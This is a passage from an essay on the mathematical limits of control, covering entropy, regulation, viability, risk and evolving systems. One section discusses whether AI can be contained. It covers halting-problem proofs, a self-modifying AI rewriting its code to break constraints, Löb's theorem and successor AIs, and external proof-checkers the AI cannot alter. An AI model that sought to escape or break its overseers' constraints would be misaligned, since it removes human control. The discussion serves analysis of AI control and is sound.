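A coin is under a cup. The controller wants it to show heads, and she can turn it over or leave it. If she can't see it, neither action makes the result less uncertain, so ΔH₀ is 0. A perfect sensor gives her 1 bit of information, which is enough to make heads certain. A sensor that is right 89 per cent of the time gives her about half a bit. If she follows it, the coin ends up heads 89 per cent of the time, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to about half a bit, the largest reduction the limit allows.

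Some systems need no measurement because ΔH₀ is large. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the person who dropped it needn't know where it landed. The thick walls of a house help in the same way. Like Ashby's law, the limit doesn't depend on whether the outcome is the desired one. A controller who misreads a perfect sensor and always turns up tails removes as much entropy as one who reads it correctly and always turns up heads.

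The data-rate theorem applies similar reasoning to errors that keep growing. Several engineers proved versions of it around 2000. In the simplest case, an error grows by a factor a at each step, and the controller has to keep it within bounds using measurements that carry R bits per step. She can do this only if

R > log₂ a.

An error that doubles each step therefore requires more than 1 bit of measurement per step. To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of length L. A measurement of R bits can divide the interval into 2^R equal parts and tell her which part contains the error. She can shift that part back to the target, but it then doubles in length. If new disturbances widen it by d, the next interval has length

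2L/2^R + d.

With 1 bit per step, the new length is L + d, so the interval grows without limit. With 2 bits, the new length is L/2 + d, and the interval settles at a length of 2d. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, where errors grow 1.9-fold, the minimum is about 0.93 bits per step. A sensor that reports only "too high" or "too low" can provide 1 bit per step, which is just above the minimum, but the interval then settles at about 20 times the width of the disturbances.

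The same arithmetic explains why feedback can succeed where forecasting fails. Suppose an error doubles at each of 30 steps. To forecast the final state to a given accuracy, an observer has to measure the starting state about a billion times more precisely than that, which takes 30 extra bits. A controller also needs about 30 bits over the 30 steps, but she can collect them one at a time with a crude instrument. She can also correct for disturbances that arrive after the first measurement, which a forecast would miss however precise that measurement was.

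### What a good regulator has to model

People often cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby to support the view that a controller needs a model of the system, and therefore some ability to predict it. The theorem has the same name as their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

The theorem concerns a regulator whose response may depend on the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and a regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If a good regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways, both responses must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. The second response is therefore unnecessary, and the simplest good regulator follows a rule that assigns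 one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because of this rule. The photographer's rule for choosing filters is a model in their sense, since it matches a filter to each level of brightness. But she can't use it to predict how bright it will be in an hour. The theorem does not prove that a good regulator contains a picture of the system or can predict its behaviour. If one response is best in every state, the simplest good regulator always gives that response, and nobody could learn anything about the system's current state by observing the regulator.

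Conant and Ashby drew the corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully for survival. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, which concerns the regulator's finished rule and not how the rule is learned. The Cybernetics Society goes further and suggests that a table must contain a model of itself to persist. A table persists because wood is rigid, and the theorem gives no reason to think that anything in the table represents it.

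The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976, comes closer to the popular claim. It applies to linear systems that face a persistent disturbance, such as a steady crosswind on an aircraft. To cancel the disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system's parameters shift slightly, a feedback controller must contain a part that can produce the same kind of signal. In a steady crosswind, the autopilot must be able to hold the rudder over after the error has disappeared. The part that does this models one type of disturbance, which is much less than a model of the aircraft and the weather.

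### Programs that nobody can check in general

Some arguments about AI use a kind of unpredictability that better measurement can't remove. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

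Safety appears to be a property of this kind. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker and wanted to know whether a program P ever stops. She could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and does something harmful once P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect safety checker can exist.

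Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this argument to advanced AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. In Haider's account of their proof, the AI is a program that can perform any computation, including operations that harm humans, and its input may describe the entire state of the world. A perfect containment procedure would have to determine, for any program and any state of the world, whether the program ever harms humans. Such a procedure would again solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

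The proof shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. A useful checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and a cautious controller can run only the programs that the checker marks as safe. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so a checker can test a simple program's move in every one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify a program like this from its source code.

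Programmers can also write programs that are easier to check, for example by setting a maximum number of repetitions for every loop. And a controller can sometimes make a prediction unnecessary. If a timer cuts the power after an hour, she knows the program will stop by then, whatever it is computing. But she still doesn't know whether the program will do harm before it stops, and a safeguard that blocks harmful actions has to recognise them.

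The drawback of this restriction is that a checker that never wrongly approves a program must reject some safe ones, which may include the most useful. How serious this is depends on the case. Someone who buys software can reject whatever she can't check, and a brewery can choose a yeast strain it knows well, but a hospital can't choose which bacteria its patients bring in.

The more serious objection is that a self-modifying system may leave the class that somebody has checked. If a noughts-and-crosses program can rewrite its own code, a test of the original version is weak evidence of what it will do next year. Yampolskiy, whose main concern is AI that keeps improving itself, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on an argument he has often heard, that a powerful enough AI could rewrite its code to break any constraint. Yudkowsky replies that this is a claim about every possible design,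 so a single counterexample would refute it. His reply is a good reason not to treat the claim as proven, but it doesn't include a counterexample.

Letting the system make only those changes that it can prove safe is an obvious remedy, but it makes building a successor difficult. Haider illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To build a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0, it would have to rely on the successor's own proofs being sound, because it can't work out everything the successor will do. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so Deep Thought 1.0 can't guarantee the soundness of a successor that reasons by the same rules. It could build one that uses weaker rules, but each generation would then be able to prove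 less than the one before.

This difficulty arises when a system must prove that all its successor's reasoning is sound. A controller outside the system can require less. She might allow only changes that come with a proof of one property, such as that the new program never sends a command to a certain machine, and check each proof with a separate program that the AI can't alter. Every new version would then have that property as long as the separation holds, which would prevent harm if the property is sufficient. Neither the halting problem nor Löb's theorem shows that this arrangement must fail. Whether anyone could maintain it against a system much more intelligent than its designers is a practical question.

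### Noticing errors in time

A controller who does without long-range foresight has to notice errors while she can still correct them. If errors grow by a factor g at each step, the smallest error she can detect is m, and the largest she can correct is M, then the longest delay she can afford between detecting an error and correcting it is

ln(M/m) / ln g steps.

The cleaner in the earlier example has to start scraping before the mould, which doubles daily, weighs one gram. If she notices it at 0.1 grams, she can wait three days, by which time it weighs 0.8 grams. On the fourth day it weighs 1.6 grams, and she is too late. An instrument that detected a patch ten times smaller would give her only about three more days, because the patch grows exponentially. Scraping ten times as much each day would give her the same extra time.

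The formula assumes that the error is visible while it is small. Some errors, such as a crack inside an aircraft wing, show no sign until they are large. Others are visible only to someone looking for them. A hospital that tests its patients for resistance to three antibiotics won't notice resistance to a fourth until a treatment fails.

Errors must also be reversible. In the experiments with chaos, when a disturbance knocked the system away from the target, the experimenters could switch off the corrections and wait, because a chaotic system returns to the neighbourhood of the target by itself. They couldn't have done this if the ribbon had snapped. Extinction is also irreversible. Someone who manages a rare species doesn't have to forecast its population for the next century, but she does have to know how small it can get before it can no longer recover, and she has to learn this without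 testing it on the only population there is.

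## Accepting a range, a probability and a limited time

A controller who can't achieve strict control can settle for a range instead of an exact state, a high probability instead of certainty, or a limited time instead of forever. Each option makes more control claims true but has a drawback.

### Holding a range

Regulation replaces the exact state with a range. Suppose that the state of a system is a single number, x, which should ideally be zero, and that at each step it changes by the rule

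x → 1.2x + u + d.

If nobody acts, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. The controller sees x and chooses an input u between −1 and 1. A disturbance d between −0.6 and 0.6 then acts, and she can't foresee it.

She can't hold x at exactly zero, because d moves it by up to 0.6 in either direction after she acts. The narrowest range she can hold is therefore ±0.6. She holds it by setting u = −1.2x, which cancels the deviation and leaves only the new disturbance. At x = 0.6 the input is −0.72, which is within her limit.

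The widest range she can hold is ±2. At the upper edge r of a range, her strongest response is −1 and the worst disturbance is 0.6, so the next state could be as high as 1.2r − 0.4. This is no higher than r only if r is at most 2. If x starts at 2.1, the worst disturbances take it to 2.12 and then 2.144, and its distance beyond 2 keeps growing by a fifth each step. A disturbance of zero would let her bring x from 2.1 back to 1.52, but she can't guarantee recovery. Beyond 8, x keeps growing even with her strongest response and the most helpful disturbances.

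Engineers call a range like ±0.6 or ±2 a robust controlled invariant set. From every state in it, some action keeps the next state inside, whichever disturbance on the list occurs. The union of two such sets is also one, so a goal set that contains any of them contains a largest one. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that from any state outside the largest one, some disturbances can force the system out of the goal set. If the goal set is ±10 and x starts at 2.1, the controller can guarantee that x stays inside for 24 steps but not for 25. Widening the goal set from ±2 to ±10 therefore gives her more time, but adds no states from which she can keep the system inside permanently.

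Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, calculated how large disturbances must be to make this kind of control impossible. In an unstable system like the example, the threshold is the largest input divided by the growth factor, here 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If disturbances can exceed this, the controller can't hold any range, however wide, even if her largest input is greater than the largest disturbance. She fails because each disturbance acts after her input and grows by a fifth before she can respond.

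In a stable system, where deviations shrink by themselves, the state can always be kept within a wide enough range. With the rule x → 0.8x + u + d and the same disturbances, x stays within ±3 even if the controller does nothing, because 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 = 3.

### Acceptable states that are already lost

A system can be in the goal set today even if no one can keep it there. Jean-Pierre Aubin, the mathematician who developed viability theory, used the term viability kernel for the states from which a system can still be kept within the bounds. In the unstable example with a goal set of ±10, the kernel is ±5 if there are no disturbances. The guaranteed kernel, which allows for every disturbance on the list, is only ±2.

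Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, apply the idea to a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Too much phosphorus harms the lake's wildlife and annoys residents and tourists. With the numbers in one of their examples, the concentration P changes at the rate

dP/dt = L − 0.7P + P⁸/(1 + P⁸),

where L is the inflow from the farms and the last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles. The farmers need L to be at least 0.1, and everybody wants P to be at most 1.4.

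Suppose the farmers cut the inflow to 0.1 overnight. According to the equation, P then falls if it starts below about 1.09, but if it starts higher, recycling drives it past 1.4. A lake at 1.2 meets both targets, yet even this cut would not keep it below 1.4. An inspector who checks only the targets would miss the problem until it was too late. In practice the farmers can reduce the inflow only gradually, so at higher inflows they have to start even earlier.

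### What a range costs

A controller who promises only a range does not control where in the range the system goes. Alvarez and colleagues note that in continuous time, every action is acceptable until the system reaches the boundary of the kernel. In the unstable example, which moves in steps, the restrictions start before the boundary. The controller may choose any input while x is within ±0.33 and may do nothing while it is within ±1.17, but at 2 she has to choose −1. If she only keeps x within ±2, it can cross from one end of the range to the other in three steps. This doesn't matter if all the states in the range are equally good. It may matter a great deal in a living population, because the population's growth rates can be different at the far end of the range.

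Somebody also has to set the bounds. In the lake example, each committee member has a set of acceptable states, and the group's goal set is the states they all accept. If there are none, they have to negotiate. Alvarez and colleagues assume that this negotiation has already succeeded, though in a real dispute it may take most of the effort. A mathematician can work out whether a bound of 1.4 is feasible, but can't determine whether it is fair to the farmers and residents.

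People may also agree on the bounds but disagree about how the system behaves. Alvarez and colleagues handle this by treating each person's model as a disturbance around a central model and looking for states that the group can maintain whichever model is right. Suppose one adviser believes deviations in the unstable example grow 1.2-fold and another believes they grow 1.3-fold. The second adviser's widest range satisfies 0.3r ≤ 0.4, so it is ±1.33. A group that wants to satisfy both advisers must use this range, which is a third narrower than the first adviser's.

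The range is too loose when it includes everything likely to happen anyway, as with the thermostat's goal set of −50 to 60 °C. In the stable example, x could reach almost 3 without the controller, so a promise to keep it within ±3 is trivial, but a promise to keep it within ±0.6 is informative. A range can be trivial even if it excludes some possible states. A mayor of Rome who promises less than a metre of snow in July will almost certainly be right whatever he does, although more snow is conceivable.

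One can test whether a target is trivial by comparing the probability of success with and without the controller. The comparison has to include the disturbances she is meant to handle, because a sprinkler system makes no difference in a year without a fire. By this test, the range ±2 is not trivial in the unstable example, because without a controller three bad disturbances in a row take x from zero to 2.18.

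### Where the probability comes from

The controller can also accept some chance of failure, so that p, the probability in the control claim, is below 100 per cent. Suppose one step in a thousand, on average, brings a jolt of 3 in the unstable example instead of the usual disturbance. That is far above 0.83, so she can't hold any range with certainty. But the chance of 100 steps without a jolt is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so she can claim to keep x within ±2 for 100 steps with 90 per cent probability.

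Experience alone can rarely establish such a probability. A safeguard with a yearly failure risk of 10 per cent has a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, so 30 years without a failure is good evidence that the risk is lower than that. Equally good evidence that the risk is below 1 per cent would take more than 300 years to collect. It would also depend on assuming that the risk is the same every year, which is already a simple model.

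Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, calculate p from a model by working backwards. They start with the states that are acceptable in the last period. For each state in the period before, they find the action that gives the best chance of ending in an acceptable state, and repeat this back to the first period. The calculation needs a probability for every disturbance, and they assume that disturbances in different periods are independent and follow the same distribution.

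In Doyen and De Lara's example, the state must stay at −1, 0 or 1. In every period the controller has to add or subtract 1, and a disturbance has a 1 per cent chance of adding another 1 and a 1 per cent chance of subtracting another 1. From −1 or 1 she moves back towards 0 and can't fail. From 0 she has to step to one side, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the disturbance pushes the same way and takes the state out of bounds. She is at 0 in roughly every second period, so over 40 periods she runs this risk about 20 times, and her chance of success is about 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. They report about 67 per cent, which is 0.99⁴⁰, but that would be right only if she ran the risk in every period, which does not follow from the rules they state. Either figure supports their broader point that a risk which looks negligible in one period becomes serious over 40.

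If the model goes out of date, p changes even though no one has recalculated it. Suppose the chance of a disturbance rises from 1 to 5 per cent in each direction. The controller's best actions stay the same, but her chance of success falls from 82 to about 36 per cent. She couldn't detect this from her own behaviour, so she has to keep checking the disturbances as well as the state.

A risk model that fits stable periods can fail in a crisis. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a law of constant extinction, by which a group's risk of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that the law fitted insects in the stable periods before and after a mass extinction about 252 million years ago. During the mass extinction, however, older lineages were more likely to disappear. Someone relying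 on risk estimates from the earlier stable period would have misjudged which insects were in danger at that time.

Rare events can largely determine p even if the model never goes out of date. Suppose a system fails only if a disturbance exceeds six standard deviations. If disturbances follow the normal distribution, this happens about twice in a billion steps. If they follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common distribution with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation, it happens about twice in a thousand. The chance of surviving 100 steps is then about 83 per cent instead of almost 100. A record of 100 earlier steps would do little to show which rate is right, because even under the second distribution it would probably contain no disturbance that large.

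In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) use a finite sample of disturbances to certify a set of starting states without knowing the disturbances' distribution. The certificate includes the probability that the system stays safe and the confidence that the sample was not misleading. The method still requires known rules, known limits on the disturbances, and future disturbances that come from the same distribution as the sample, and an evolving system can violate all three requirements.

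### Risks that add up

Controllers can also promise less by limiting how long the promise lasts. In the unstable example with disturbances of up to 0.9, no range is permanently safe, because 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.83. Even so, a controller who starts at zero can guarantee that x stays within ±10 for 18 steps. Her promise does not cover the nineteenth step. If she cares only about keeping the promise, she can let x finish at 9.4, where the next controller cannot prevent failure.

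Accepting a probability doesn't make her control permanent here. Suppose each step has a small chance of a disturbance close to 0.9 in either direction. About twenty of these in a row, each pushing x further from zero, will take it out of ±10 whatever she does. Such a run may have only a one-in-a-billion chance, but over unlimited time it is certain to happen. Wu and colleagues prove a general version for systems with fixed rules and independent disturbances from one distribution, showing that some starting state has a chance of remaining in a bounded goal set for ever if and only if the set contains a range that is safe against every possible disturbance.

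Populations of organisms face a similar problem. *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct* (Jagers and Zuyev, 2020) considers populations that, on average, stop growing above a certain size. Every such population eventually dies out if the chance that the next change is a death never falls below some fixed minimum. A long enough run of deaths is always possible, and the population never stays large enough for long enough to escape that risk. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) also concludes that extinction in finite time is inevitable in models that count individuals and limit their number.

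These results concern dangers that don't go away. A safeguard with a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent, like the one described earlier, has no chance of lasting for ever. But if the risk is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the yearly risks add up to 10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 20 per cent, and the chance of lasting for ever is about 82 per cent.

If each yearly risk is below 100 per cent, permanent survival has a positive probability exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. For small risks, this probability is roughly e^(−sum). If the risks fall too slowly, their sum is infinite and the probability is zero. The table compares four cases that all start at 1 per cent, where t is the number of the year.

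| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent throughout | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent | 0 |
| 1/(99 + t) | 50 per cent | 9 per cent | 0 |
| 1 per cent, halving every decade | 82 per cent | 82 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1/(9 + t)² | 91 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

In the second case the risk falls every year and approaches zero, yet failure is certain in the end. Lindy's law, a rule of thumb about things that do not wear out, such as technologies, describes the same kind of decline. Under this law, the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out what follows if the expected remaining lifetime is proportional to age. For example, if the expected remaining lifetime always equals the current age, the yearly risk at age L is 2/L, which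 falls as it ages. Something that has lasted 100 years then has a 25 per cent chance of reaching 200 and a 1 per cent chance of reaching 1,000, and its chance of survival approaches zero over longer periods.

### Whether an evolving system could last

Permanent control is therefore mathematically possible if the risks fall fast enough. *What is existential security* summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument to this effect about the survival of humanity, from his book *The Precipice*. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent in the first century and fell by a tenth in each century after that, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering one. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because institutions that manage risk can protect many later centuries and there may be a limited number of new dangers to discover.

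Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine the same condition in an economic model in which the risk depends on technology. If technology stops developing at a level that carries any risk, catastrophe is eventually certain. Survival requires the risk to keep falling. They argue that this could happen because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. They also acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted, rather than defended, the idea that today's dangers are temporary.

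One of their examples shows how easily a growing danger can cancel improvements in protection. Suppose protective measures reduce the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while the danger itself grows as (1 + t)^k. The risk at time t is then (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and the chance is zero, even though the protective measures improve as fast as before. The controller of an evolving system may be in this position, because the system can adapt to her measures, as bacteria can.

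The fossil record doesn't settle whether lineages become less likely to go extinct as they age. Under Van Valen's law, which *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* restricts to lineages in the same ecological context, the risk stays constant with age and every lineage eventually dies out. *Origins of Biodiversity* reports that later studies found some effect of age, but that its direction varies. Even where older groups survive better, they may not have become safer. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) points out that vulnerable groups disappear first, so the survivors are increasingly those that were robust from the start.

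Suppose half of a set of lineages have a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each period and the other half have a 1 per cent risk. The average risk among the surviving lineages falls from 5.5 per cent at first to about 2.2 per cent after 20 periods, though no lineage's risk has changed. The average then approaches 1 per cent, so the cumulative risk grows without limit and every lineage eventually dies out. A controller who sees failures becoming rarer should therefore check whether her methods have improved or the difficult cases have gone.

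Real declines in the yearly risk of extinction are possible too. Suppose each organism in a population of ten has an even chance of dying every year, independently of the others, and the survivors always refill the habitat. The chance that all ten die in one year is 1 in 1,024, so the population will eventually die out. But if the habitat has room for one more organism each year, the yearly risks are 1/1,024, 1/2,048 and so on, which add up to 1/512. The population then has a better than 99.8 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Jagers and Zuyev's result does not apply here because the population has no fixed upper limit.

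This works only if the deaths are independent and the habitat can keep growing. A disease with a fixed yearly chance of killing every organism makes the total risk infinite again. Organisms that descend from the same ancestors often share weaknesses, so having more copies may not protect against such a disease. A finite habitat also cannot keep growing forever.

So an evolving system could meet the condition, but nobody has good evidence that a real one does. Evolution can produce new dangers as well as new defences, and a controller would have to know that dangers, including those that don't exist yet, will keep becoming rarer or milder for ever. Few practical aims need this. As *what is existential security* points out, even a constant risk is tolerable if it is low enough and there is an end date. A hospital that wants to keep resistant infections below its limit for ten years with 90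 per cent probability can accept a risk of about 1 per cent a year, and it has to justify that figure only for those ten years.

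## Systems whose own rules change

Most of the results so far assume that the controller knows how the system changes from one step to the next, or can learn this once and keep using it. In an evolving system this knowledge goes out of date and may be hard to replace. Goldenfeld and Woese point out that a modeller usually describes a system by rules, such as differential equations. If the rules evolve, she has to add rules for how they change. But those can evolve too, so she ends up with "an infinite hierarchy" of rules.

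They attribute the hierarchy to self-reference, because evolution can act on its own mechanisms. Bacteria, for example, have genes for proteins that repair copying errors in DNA. A mutation that disables one of these genes makes further mutations more frequent throughout the genome. The gene is part of the population's state, since some bacteria have the working version and others don't, but it also helps determine how that state changes.

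Goldenfeld and Woese find the same gap in game theory. Its standard models fix in advance what each player gains or loses from every combination of moves, but real organisms change their surroundings as they compete, which changes the gains and losses. Simulations of digital organisms also run on rules that a programmer chose beforehand, and they generally don't produce qualitatively new behaviour.

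Their own solution is to start from a system with infinitely many dimensions that spontaneously collapses into a series of simpler ones, each containing some representation of the levels above it. They cite a mathematical prototype but admit that it has very little direct biological interpretation. Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, quote the regress and treat it as a process that takes place over time. They conjecture that organisms repeatedly reach the limits of what they can encode about their environment, and that major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life, remove one set of limits and create another. This might explain why organisms become more complex, but it doesn't provide a way to steer them.

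A simpler way to stop the regress is to count the rules as part of the state. A computer program that rewrites itself is stored in memory, and the processor executes instructions in the same way throughout, so one fixed rule is enough if the state includes the memory. Similarly, the laws of chemistry stay the same when a repair gene mutates. The hierarchy appears because biologists describe bacteria by genes and growth rates instead of by atoms, since nobody could measure all the atoms or calculate what they will do. Abramsky and colleagues want models between these extremes, including algorithms that can change their rules for changing their rules.

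### How much of the hierarchy matters

A controller may not need the whole hierarchy. Suppose the mould from the earlier examples multiplies by a factor g each day, the cleaner then scrapes off at most one gram, and 0.1 grams of new mould settles overnight. With g = 2, the 0.1 grams grow to 0.2 and she removes all of it. She can remove all the mould each day until g exceeds 10, when the 0.1 grams grow to more than one gram.

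If g rises by 0.1 every day, she can keep the mould down for 80 days. If the daily rise itself grows by 0.01 each day, she can keep it down for only 31 days. A further level of change could shorten the period again. But if she knows that this mould can never grow more than fivefold in a day, she can promise to keep it down indefinitely without knowing any of the rules for how g changes.

So an endless hierarchy is a problem for her only if she can't find a bound that holds for the period of her claim. Living things have such bounds. A cell needs time to copy its DNA, for example, so no mutation will make bacteria divide every second. But these bounds are often too loose to help. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can double 72 times in a day.

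### New functions that nobody can list

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) makes the stronger claim that the space of possible states changes too, in ways that nobody can state beforehand. In evolution, it argues, the variables that matter to survival appear along the way, whereas the edges of a billiard table fix all the possible positions of the balls before anyone strikes one.

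Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish float at a given depth without effort. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water had got into some of them. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in them, although selection hadn't favoured the bladder as a home for worms. Longo and colleagues call this relation enablement, because the bladder makes the worm's way of life possible without causing it. They also argue that nobody could list all the existing human features that might acquire new functions in the next three million years, partly because nobody could know when the list was complete.

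Kauffman and Roli (2021) make the same argument about a screwdriver in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. Besides turning screws, it can open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection in 1265. They conclude that a screwdriver's uses are indefinite in number, have no natural order, and cannot be deduced from one another. A set is determined by its members, so in their view the future uses of a thing do not form a set. Without sets, there is no state space from which to choose a goal set.

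Kauffman and Roli also argue that the universe is too small and young to try out most possibilities. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. They calculate that making each one once would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, even if every particle made a new one in the shortest physically meaningful time. Their figures actually give about 10¹²⁰ times, which strengthens their argument. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history. This doesn't show that the others can't be described, because the count of 10²⁶⁰ comes from a complete description of the possible proteins.

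The claim has a weaker version, in which the obstacle is only practical. *Biocosmology* (2022) describes the impossibility of writing predictive laws for biological complexity as "at the very least" pragmatic, and notes that others think it holds in principle. In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a reviewer asked Kauffman and Roli which kind of obstacle they meant, since the positions of an organism's molecules might specify a state space in principle, even if nobody could calculate with it. Kauffman and Roli replied that the obstacle is "ontological, because possibilities are ontological", meaning that it lies in the world and not just in what people know.

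The argument about sets is weaker than the examples. Mathematicians often reason about sets that nobody can list. No procedure lists all the computer programs that run forever, yet every program either belongs to that set or doesn't. Kauffman and Roli respond to a similar comparison with real numbers by saying that mathematicians write real numbers in a known alphabet, while future uses don't yet have names. This response works only if physics doesn't already provide an alphabet in which someone could have described the swim bladder before it evolved.

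### Testing the claim mathematically

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) assumes that physics provides a fixed set of microscopic states. A variable such as "floats" or "sinks" sorts those states into groups. A system of two bits has four states, which can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. If the number of states is finite, someone could in principle list every variable that biology might ever need. If the system is also deterministic, they could follow it until it repeats itself and find out which variables ever matter. No real computer could do this for an organism, but that is a practical obstacle.

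In an infinite system, no procedure can list all the groupings. Palessandro relies little on this, because most groupings have no physical meaning. He constructs a system in which the list of useful variables is complete from the start. The system has one visible bit and an infinite row of hidden bits. At each step, a separate process either leaves the hidden bits alone or selects one and copies it to the visible bit. Predicting the visible bit then requires knowing the selected hidden bit.

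If the process chooses the hidden bits in order, the relevant variable keeps changing, but anyone can predict which comes next. Suppose instead that the process runs every possible computer program side by side, a step at a time, and chooses each hidden bit when the program with the same number stops. The hundredth bit will then matter only if the hundredth program eventually stops. Determining whether each program stops is the halting problem again, so no procedure can determine in general which variables will matter.

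Troy Day proved a related theorem about open-ended populations, whose DNA can change in content and length without limit. In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution* (2011), he asks whether a theory could determine if the 1918 strain of influenza will ever cause another pandemic. If a model has only a few strains and a limited number of people, one can find out by running it until it settles down or repeats. An open-ended population never returns to an earlier state, so running the model may never give an answer.

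Day proves that one can use a theory to determine whether any given state will ever occur only if evolution is progressive, which means that the possible states can be numbered so that the number always rises. To find out whether state 500 will occur, one runs the model until the number passes 500. If the state hasn't occurred by then, it never will. Without such a numbering, no single method can settle the question for every state, even when the rules from one generation to the next are completely known.

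Both proofs concern what will ever happen, with no time limit, so neither rules out a control claim with an end date. In Palessandro's system, anyone can calculate which variables matter at a given time by running the system up to that time. The same is true of Day's populations if their rules are known and deterministic. A hospital with a ten-year target doesn't need to know whether a strain will appear in the eleventh year. In practice, though, the hospital doesn't know the rules well enough to simulate even ten years.

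Kauffman could object that Palessandro assumed a fixed state space, which Kauffman denies exists. But if a complete physical description of a fish and the water around it determines whether the fish floats, the microscopic states already include fish that float in this way, even if no biologist has thought to describe them. In that case, the examples show a limit on what people can describe and foresee. A controller who cannot use the microscopic description faces that limit whether or not the state space is fixed.

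### Goals in coarse terms

People can set goals even if nobody can list the possible states. If the goal is that a patient lives, the doctor needs a way to test whether the patient is alive, not a list of every bodily state that counts as being alive. The test works just as well if the infection resists her drug by a mechanism nobody has seen before. The hospital can likewise check whether it is meeting its limit of one resistant infection in a hundred, provided that its laboratory can recognise resistance by growing the bacteria in the presence of the drug.

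However, a coarse goal must leave out the right details. It can stay useful through many changes in the system if it names the outcome people care about rather than one way that outcome comes about. For example, "No bacterium in this ward has gene X" is a precise goal, but it would become worthless if a new gene had the same effect.

Kauffman and Roli consider a related objection, that biologists might have approximate theories of evolution, as physicists have of complicated materials. They reply that without knowing all the possibilities, nobody can define a probability or estimate how wrong the theory might be. For a coarse goal, however, the complete list of outcomes can be very short. For example, a patient will be either alive or dead a year from now. The disturbances remain unlisted, so Kauffman's examples challenge the disturbances and the probability in a control claim more than its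 goal set.

Insurers face a mild form of this problem. They can't list every way a house might burn down, but they can count how many houses do. Similarly, if 180 of the last 200 patients with an infection survived, a doctor can start by estimating that the next patient has a 90 per cent chance of survival. Estimates from past cases fail if surprises become more frequent or more serious.

Evidence suggests that evolution is more predictable in broad terms than in detail. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* compares it to a gas, whose pressure is predictable even though the path of each particle is not. Certain traits reliably occur in certain environments, and some changes in traits go with particular genetic changes. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls evolution "remarkably predictable" because unrelated lineages often arrive at similar solutions. Longo and colleagues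 themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes. The philosopher Pence observes that biologists regularly make predictive models of evolution even though people often call it unpredictable.

This evidence doesn't always help a controller. Eyes may be likely to evolve eventually, but no one can infer from that when they will. *Are There Laws of Genome Evolution?* also warns that statistical laws don't make particular histories predictable, which matters to someone who manages one hospital and can't average over a thousand.

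Coarse terms can also go out of date. Doctors used to judge whether a patient was alive mainly by heartbeat and breathing. In the twentieth century, ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to decide whether these patients were alive. The goal of keeping a patient alive was still worded the same way, but somebody had to choose what "alive" meant in a case that the people who set the goal had not foreseen.

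### Rules that change because of the controller

A system may also change its behaviour because someone is controlling it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found in past data can disappear once a government bases a policy on it, because people take the policy into account. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

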